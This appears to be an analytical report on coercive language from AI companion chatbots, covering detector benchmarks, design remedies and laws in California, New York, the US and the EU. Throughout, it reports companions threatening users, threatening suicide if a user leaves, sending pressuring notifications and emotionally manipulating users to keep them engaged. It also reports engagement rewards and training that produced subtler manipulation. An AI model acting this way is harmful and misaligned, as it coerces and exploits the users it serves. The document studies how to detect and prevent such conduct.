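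The notification "I could be better" was coercive because it reached the user outside any scene, while she was visiting her real boyfriend. The words aren't a threat by themselves, and in a chat they might be a harmless line from a jealous boyfriend. The user put up with the messages, which is a reason not to exaggerate the harm, but they were still not part of a story.

In a detective story, a smuggler tells a witness, "Talk and I'll drown you." The user is writing the detective and wants to know what happens next. The threat isn't addressed to the user, so a filter that blocked it would damage the story for no benefit. The threat should be judged differently if the witness is the user's real brother. The Texas lawsuit alleges something of this kind, since the parents whom the chatbot reportedly discussed killing were real.

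### Where the conditions fail

Many people won't use a stopping tool even if it works. Shy players hesitate to tap an X-Card in front of friends, and a user who feels responsible for a companion's feelings may find it just as hard to stop. The man who asked his anxious ChatGPT partner about its worries was trying to comfort it, so he had no reason to look for a way to stop. When a frightened user plays along, they look the same as a user who is enjoying the role-play.

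The condition about real life will also flag scenes that people want. Someone who is preparing to confront an abusive former partner may need the character to use his name and repeat what he said. The Reddit user who rehearsed old crises found this kind of practice valuable. A companion could allow it if the user explicitly asked for it, but a person in serious trouble might also explicitly ask to be threatened with real facts.

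The crisis override has the same weakness. When a character says she wants to die, the line may be only part of the story, or it may express what the user feels. A companion that stops every such scene takes a safe place to practise away from some of the people who value it most, but one that never stops will sometimes continue a dark story with a suicidal user. No wording of the rule avoids both mistakes, although the companion can at least step out of character and ask whether the user feels that way too.

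Some people, such as those in Lee and colleagues' study, don't think of their relationship as role-play. They have accepted no scene, so under the conditions, every threat from their companion counts as aimed at them. That seems right for a threat of suicide, but less obviously right for a couple's running joke about locking each other out of the house, which a human partner would understand without any formal agreement.

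Finally, the conditions cover only threats and other coercive language. A companion that says it has one more thing to tell the user before they go isn't making a threat, and it would fail only if "resist" included teasing as well as force.

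## Detecting, preventing and regulating coercive replies

Someone who read a whole conversation could usually tell whether a threat was part of the story. But companion apps send too many messages for people to check each one before it is sent, so a company that wants to catch threats aimed at users needs screening software. That software still makes many mistakes, and some of the most promising remedies don't need it.

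### How a detector reads a conversation

A detector is usually a second language model that checks the companion's replies. Some detectors are guard models, which developers train only to label text as safe or unsafe. A general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude can do the same job if given written definitions of each harm. In both cases, the software marks who wrote each message and prompts the model to classify the latest reply. The app can then send the reply, replace it or show a warning.

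The detector needs the earlier messages because the same line can be harmless in one conversation and coercive in another. "I'll be waiting up for you" is usually affectionate, but it can sound threatening when a jealous character sends it to a woman who has just mentioned her boyfriend. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of unhealthy dependence on companions, argues that one message gives only partial information about whether someone's use has become compulsive. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* took context into account by judging each Replika reply against the user's previous message. Agreeing with a user, for example, may be supportive in an ordinary chat but harmful when the user is at serious risk.

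*CompanionSafe* (October 2026) trained its detector, CompanionGuard, on the conversations in which companions had failed the project's own tests. The researchers found the first harmful reply in each conversation and made two training examples. If a companion sent two kind replies and then blocked the door, for example, the conversation through the second reply became a safe example, and the conversation through the third became an unsafe one, labelled "control". The researchers discarded everything after the first harmful reply.

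The two examples in each pair differ only in the last exchange, so the model has to learn what changed. The detector wrongly flagged 27.05% of safe examples when trained on these pairs, compared with 45.9% when trained on whole conversations.

### CompanionGuard's results

The researchers tested CompanionGuard on 857 examples that they had kept out of training, and reported its performance as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful replies that the detector flags. It comes to

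F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

and the researchers multiply it by 100. For example, a detector with 25 correct flags and 14 mistakes of either kind would score about 78.

Control is the category closest to coercive language. It covers commands, restrictions and threats that limit the user's choices, including the choice to continue or end the conversation. The table compares CompanionGuard with three general guard models given the same written policy.

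| Detector | F1 on control | F1 on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 78.12 | 46.15 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 22.86 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0 | 0 |

A score of 0 means that a model never correctly put a reply in that category. CompanionGuard is a version of Llama Guard 3, so further training on 16,846 relevant examples made a very large difference.

The comparison favours CompanionGuard because its training and test examples came from the same simulated conversations. The test also has only 528 harmful examples across 13 categories, or about 41 per category, so a handful of errors would noticeably change the score for the control category. The categories also overlap, so a companion that threatens suicide if the user leaves could count as control, manipulation, self-harm or physical aggression, which includes violence against itself. A detector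 loses points for choosing the wrong category, although an app mainly needs it to flag the reply as harmful.

On the simpler question of whether a reply is safe, CompanionGuard had an F1 score of 77.46, slightly below GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no special training. A detector that flagged every reply would have scored 76.2, because most of the test examples were harmful. The published accuracy and F1 together imply that CompanionGuard flagged 390 of the 528 harmful examples and 89 of the 329 safe ones. That is much more useful than flagging everything, but the F1 score is only slightly higher because the formula doesn't count safe replies correctly left unflagged.

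### Results on real conversations

*CompanionHarm* (August 2026), by Renwen Zhang and colleagues, provides a harder test with 1,391 real conversations, 420 of them harmful. It uses the same 13 categories as Zhang's earlier study of Replika screenshots. According to *CompanionSafe*, CompanionGuard's F1 on this dataset was only 41.96. With an accuracy of 73.54%, that means it caught about 133 of the 420 harmful conversations (32%) and wrongly flagged about 81 of the 971 safe ones (8%). CompanionGuard was trained on conversations between language models in which the simulated user tried hard to provoke a failure, and real users probably write differently.

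If coercive replies are rare, even a false alarm rate of 8% would make most alarms false. If one reply in a thousand were coercive and the same rates applied, the detector would catch 32 of the 100 coercive replies in a set of 100,000. It would also flag about 8,300 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct.

In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) tested how well 20 general-purpose models detect harm. They collected 43,851 Replika conversations that Reddit users had posted between January 2021 and January 2026. Six smaller models screened these for harm, and the researchers reviewed 2,295 that at least four of the six had flagged. They kept 2,123, of which 465 were harmless.

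GPT-4o was the most accurate model, categorizing about 86% of the conversations correctly, but it wrongly flagged 25% of the harmless ones. Mistral Medium 3 wrongly flagged 90% of them. A small Qwen model wrongly flagged only 3%, but it categorized barely half of all the conversations correctly. In one harmless scene, a man drags the user's character away screaming while Replika's character slips towards the exit. Some models classified this as physical aggression, although the user was telling the story along with Replika.

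When the best model used the label "control", it was right 91% of the time, but no model reached 80% for "manipulation". This suggests that a companion that gives orders will be easier to detect than one that makes its user feel guilty.

The false alarm rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary chat, because most of the screening models had flagged even the harmless conversations. But the published rates are hard to reconcile with that selection. If at least four of the six models had flagged every harmless conversation, the six false alarm rates should add up to at least 400%, but they add up to 268%. The models gave both a safe-or-unsafe verdict and a category, and the researchers may have used one for screening and the other for scoring.

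The reference labels also have a weakness. One person labelled every conversation, then revised the labels after seeing the models' answers, so those answers partly shaped the labels used to judge them.

CompanionGuard scored 59.32 on this collection for telling safe messages from unsafe ones, about twice the score of Llama Guard 3 with the same policy. That is still too low to let a detector block messages without anyone checking its decisions.

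### What detectors count as harm

More accurate detectors would still flag some consensual fiction, because the definitions they apply often treat it as harmful. Ren and colleagues call a conversation unsafe if the user raises an inappropriate topic and the companion goes along with it, and their sexual category includes scenes that the user enjoys. CompanionGuard's definition of physical aggression covers simulated violence against anyone, so a detector that applied it perfectly would flag a violent mafia romance that the user had chosen and was enjoying.

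CompanionGuard also reads the dialogue without the character card, so it can't take into account whether the user chose a kidnapper or a friendly character. A companion app could give its detector the card, the greeting the user saw, and a record of whether the user has tried to leave or stop the scene. The detector could then make more specific checks, such as whether the latest reply tries to stop a user who really wants to leave. Nobody has published a test of such a detector. Researchers would need new labels to run one, because existing datasets label the type of harm but not whether the user agreed to it.

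The app's response to a flagged reply matters as much as the detector's accuracy. A false alarm is serious if the app deletes the character or suspends the user, but much less so if it just generates another reply, since the user loses only one line they never saw. The app could also hide the reply and let the user decide whether to read it. Chen and Hiniker describe a similar tool on the dating app Bumble that blurs nude images in messages and lets recipients choose to view, block or report them.

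### Training data and character training

If models learned to threaten from fiction, a companion company could add training scenes in which partners accept a goodbye, have a life of their own and stop when asked. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues on stories about AI, adding good examples reduced bad choices much more than removing text did. Removing stories about jealous lovers from the training data might not work, and it would require searching an enormous amount of text and make the model worse at writing thrillers.

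A developer could also check that the characters in its role-play data match their descriptions. It would keep a scene in which a possessive man blocks the door, but with a character card that describes him as possessive, so that the model learns to associate the behaviour with that sort of character. Unlike banning villains, this keeps dark stories available, but someone has to sort the data, and even a gentle character will still have a small chance of becoming coercive.

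Chen and Hiniker recommend that a companion match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it. They base this on social penetration theory, which holds that people keep noticing how close others want to be and adjust. This would help most with unwanted advances and sudden possessiveness. It would be worse for users who want the companion to take the lead, because a character that only mirrors them can't surprise them.

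### Limits on character cards

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) put 5,000 test questions to 16 platforms and found what they call a critical safety deficit. If the threats come from users and writers, platforms could check character cards before publication and reject those that describe a captor or an abuser.

Such a ban would remove a lot of fiction people like, including stories about characters who are violent only to protect the user. It would also miss many threats, because most character cards say too little for a checker to find anything. The woman who received a suicide threat had chosen a character who seemed to be a gentleman, so a ban would have helped her only if his card revealed what he was like.

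A milder rule would let writers keep their dangerous characters but require the greeting to tell users about any captivity or abuse in the definition. Writers would lose some plot twists, and a warning might put off a few users, but people who want a mafia boss would still get one. The app could also prevent any card from changing how a companion handles a goodbye or a request to stop.

### Taking engagement out of the reward

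A company that suspects its training rewards threats can exclude messages users send after saying goodbye from its scoring. Chai's main label counted any further message as a success, even an angry one. Excluding these messages would be simple and would remove the clearest case in which keeping someone in a conversation against their wishes raises the score.

Dropping conversation length from the reward would cost companies more. But Chai got more users to return after a month by scoring replies on whether users accepted them. A company that sells subscriptions might therefore lose little, while one that shows adverts during chats would lose revenue sooner.

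Filtering threats out of the training conversations while keeping the same reward is a weaker fix, because the models Williams and colleagues trained this way sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

### Accepting goodbyes

An app can sometimes prevent coercive replies to departing users without a detector. If the user presses an exit button, the software can close the session without generating another message, so the character can't object. After a break-up, it can also turn off notifications from that companion.

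Typed goodbyes are harder to interpret, because "I'm leaving" may come from the user or from their character. When it isn't clear, the app could ask in a plain box outside the story whether the user wants to end the chat. If only the character was leaving, the question would interrupt the scene for a few seconds. Some users like being coaxed to stay, and the app could offer this as an opt-in setting, although a user who is attached to the companion might turn it on for worrying reasons.

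A companion that gets no turn after the user says goodbye can't answer the goodbye with a threat, whether the threat would have come from a novel in its training data, its character card or the reward used to train it. This remedy doesn't prevent threats in the middle of a conversation.

### Stepping out of character

A stop command should go to the app and not to the character, who may treat it as dialogue. The software could pause the scene, explain in ordinary language that the story has stopped, and ask how to continue. It should also remove the unwanted passage from the text sent to the model, because the model will otherwise process it again before every reply.

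If the detector rather than the user triggers the pause, it can interrupt consensual scenes. Someone rehearsing a confrontation with a former partner could be cut off just as the exercise becomes useful. People who don't consider their relationship role-play may also be upset when their companion suddenly sounds like a customer service agent. The app can reduce this distress by putting the message in a separate box, so the character doesn't seem to have changed personality.

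### Age checks

An app that gives children stronger protection has to identify which users are children. Children can easily enter a false date of birth. Stronger checks require documents, a face scan or information from the phone's operating system, and adults may not want to connect their identity to a romantic chat history. Age checks can also wrongly shut out adults or admit children. Strictly separating children from adults does not protect adults who receive threats, such as the 21-year-olds in Chen and Hiniker's study.

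### What companies' own rules cover

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, tells the model not to manipulate users against their interests, and includes threats among its examples. Businesses can give Claude another name and personality, but they can't switch this protection off. The constitution compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same in every role. Users can still ask for a villain, so the rule leaves room for threats within a story.

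The autumn 2025 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, discourages language that isolates users or makes them rely emotionally on the assistant. In December 2025, OpenAI added rules for teenagers that exclude immersive romantic role-play and first-person violent role-play, even as fiction. These rules would stop a model from playing a possessive boyfriend for a 15-year-old, but adults have more freedom.

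Character.AI has relied on a notice telling users that the character is not a real person and that what it says should be treated as fiction. This may help someone who thinks an employee is typing the replies, but it doesn't stop the character from resisting when a user says goodbye. Replika lets users change relationship settings and vote messages down, though some reviewers said that these didn't stop its advances. xAI instructed its companion Ani to be possessive, which in effect required coercive behaviour.

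A written rule only describes what a company intends. When the ChatGPT partner expressed worry that its user might stop talking to it, it applied the kind of pressure that OpenAI's rule discourages.

### California's two laws

California has the most detailed rules on companion chatbots. Its first law on them, SB 243, dates from October 2025. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not customer-service bots or most video-game characters (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human. They must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.

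The law has no general rule against threats or coercion, but its wording about suicide content seems broad enough to include a companion that says it will kill itself if the user leaves. That would cover the worst threat in Chen and Hiniker's study, even though the user was an adult. However, the law requires the operator to maintain a protocol, and one bad message doesn't prove that it had none. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that individuals can sue for at least $1,000, but the law requires them to show that a violation injured them.

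If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to prevent the companion from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

California's second law, SB 1119, comes much closer to regulating coercive language, but mainly for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that even OpenAI supported it. Some industry groups had objected that an earlier draft was too prescriptive and would burden start-ups most, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that draft, *SB 1119* (2026).

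The main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from doing any of the following with a child:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- asking for purchases as a way to keep the relationship going
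- encouraging the child to hide their use or get around parental controls

A companion that told a 14-year-old "If you leave me, I'll kill myself" would probably break the first three rules. A bully character that threatened to hurt the child might break none of them, but the operator must also assess and reduce the risk of severe psychological harm, and that duty could cover the bully's threats.

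Several default settings would also help. Push notifications are off, so a jealous character couldn't keep sending them to a child throughout the day. The chatbot doesn't carry memories from one conversation to the next, and a child can use it for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A parent or child can sue over actual harm, and public prosecutors can enforce the law.

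The law lets operators either determine users' ages from operating system or app store signals, or apply the children's protections to everybody. Few romance apps could accept the second option, since the companion would have to stop simulating romance with adults. Their operators will presumably check ages and exclude children, which also frees them from most of the other duties. Adults will then have only SB 243's protections.

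SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. GovBuddy notes that most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed. If the deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, children may have neither the old protections nor the new ones for the first six months of that year.

### New York, federal regulators and the EU

New York's companion law has been in force since November 2025. It requires a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. Like SB 243, it applies to adults, but it focuses on what users say, so a companion could threaten a user who had shown no sign of crisis without triggering the protocol.

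In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. They included OpenAI, xAI and the company behind Character.AI. The FTC asked how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The second question bears directly on the engagement explanation. The inquiry is a study, so it does not accuse the companies of breaking the law or create a rule against threats.

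The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include some coercive messages to adults. Chen and Hiniker point to the FTC's case against Match Group, a dating company that used notifications of supposed romantic interest to sell subscriptions. The resulting order restricts deceptive advertising and requires easier cancellation. A companion that starts an argument just before the free messages run out is similar in some ways. But a regulator would need more than evidence of the character's behavior, because it would have to show that the company was responsible for an unfair or deceptive practice.

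The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter in which 42 state attorneys general told AI developers that manipulating users to increase retention is a dark pattern. That argument could bring coercive replies under ordinary consumer law, without a special law on companions, although the letter doesn't have the force of a court decision.

The EU has the broadest prohibition. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. The article protects adults, and the distortion can be the aim or the effect of the technique.

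A companion that used suicide threats to keep lonely users from leaving might well fall under this ban. A single arm grab in a fifteen-minute chat almost certainly wouldn't, because the harm is too small. The word "purposefully" is also hard to apply when a threat emerges from training and nobody chose it, so evidence of what caused the threat could decide a case. An instruction to be possessive would be much stronger evidence of purpose than a line the model happened to draw from novels.

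| Law | Who is protected | Does it reach coercive language? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Mainly threats involving suicide or self-harm |
| California SB 1119, from July 2027 | Children, or everyone if the app doesn't check ages | Pressure to stay, directly; other threats through the duty to reduce harm |
| New York companion law, in force | All users | No; it covers crisis protocols and disclosure |
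| US consumer-protection law, in force | All consumers | Possibly, if the practice is unfair or deceptive |
| EU AI Act, Article 5, in force | Everyone in the EU | Yes, if manipulation is likely to cause significant harm |

### The courts and Character.AI's bankruptcy

In the United States, a law banning threatening replies would raise the question of whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. The most important ruling so far came in the lawsuit against Character.AI over Sewell Setzer's death. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that early stage, to treat the output as speech.

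She did not rule out protection for chatbot output, and she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. That right may be the stronger argument for companion fiction, because an adult who wants to read a threatening scene has an interest in reading it whether or not the model can express anything.

The ruling also let the family argue that the app was a defective product. This argument suits coercive replies fairly well, because a court can examine how the company designed the app without asking what the chatbot meant. A family would still have to prove that the design caused the injury. The case settled in January 2026, before a jury or an appeal court could consider either question, so other judges can still disagree with Conway.

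Bankruptcy now complicates the remaining claims against Character.AI. In the United States, bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, and people who say the company harmed them must join its other creditors. States can usually continue cases like Kentucky's, which enforce consumer or safety laws, but can't simply collect any money they win. The Illinois attorney general has asked the bankruptcy court for consumer protections.

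A bankruptcy court may also let a buyer take over the app free of many old claims, though new laws would still apply to whoever runs it next. The old chats, character cards and training records could show whether engagement training made threats more common, but a buyer with no interest in that question might have little reason to keep them.
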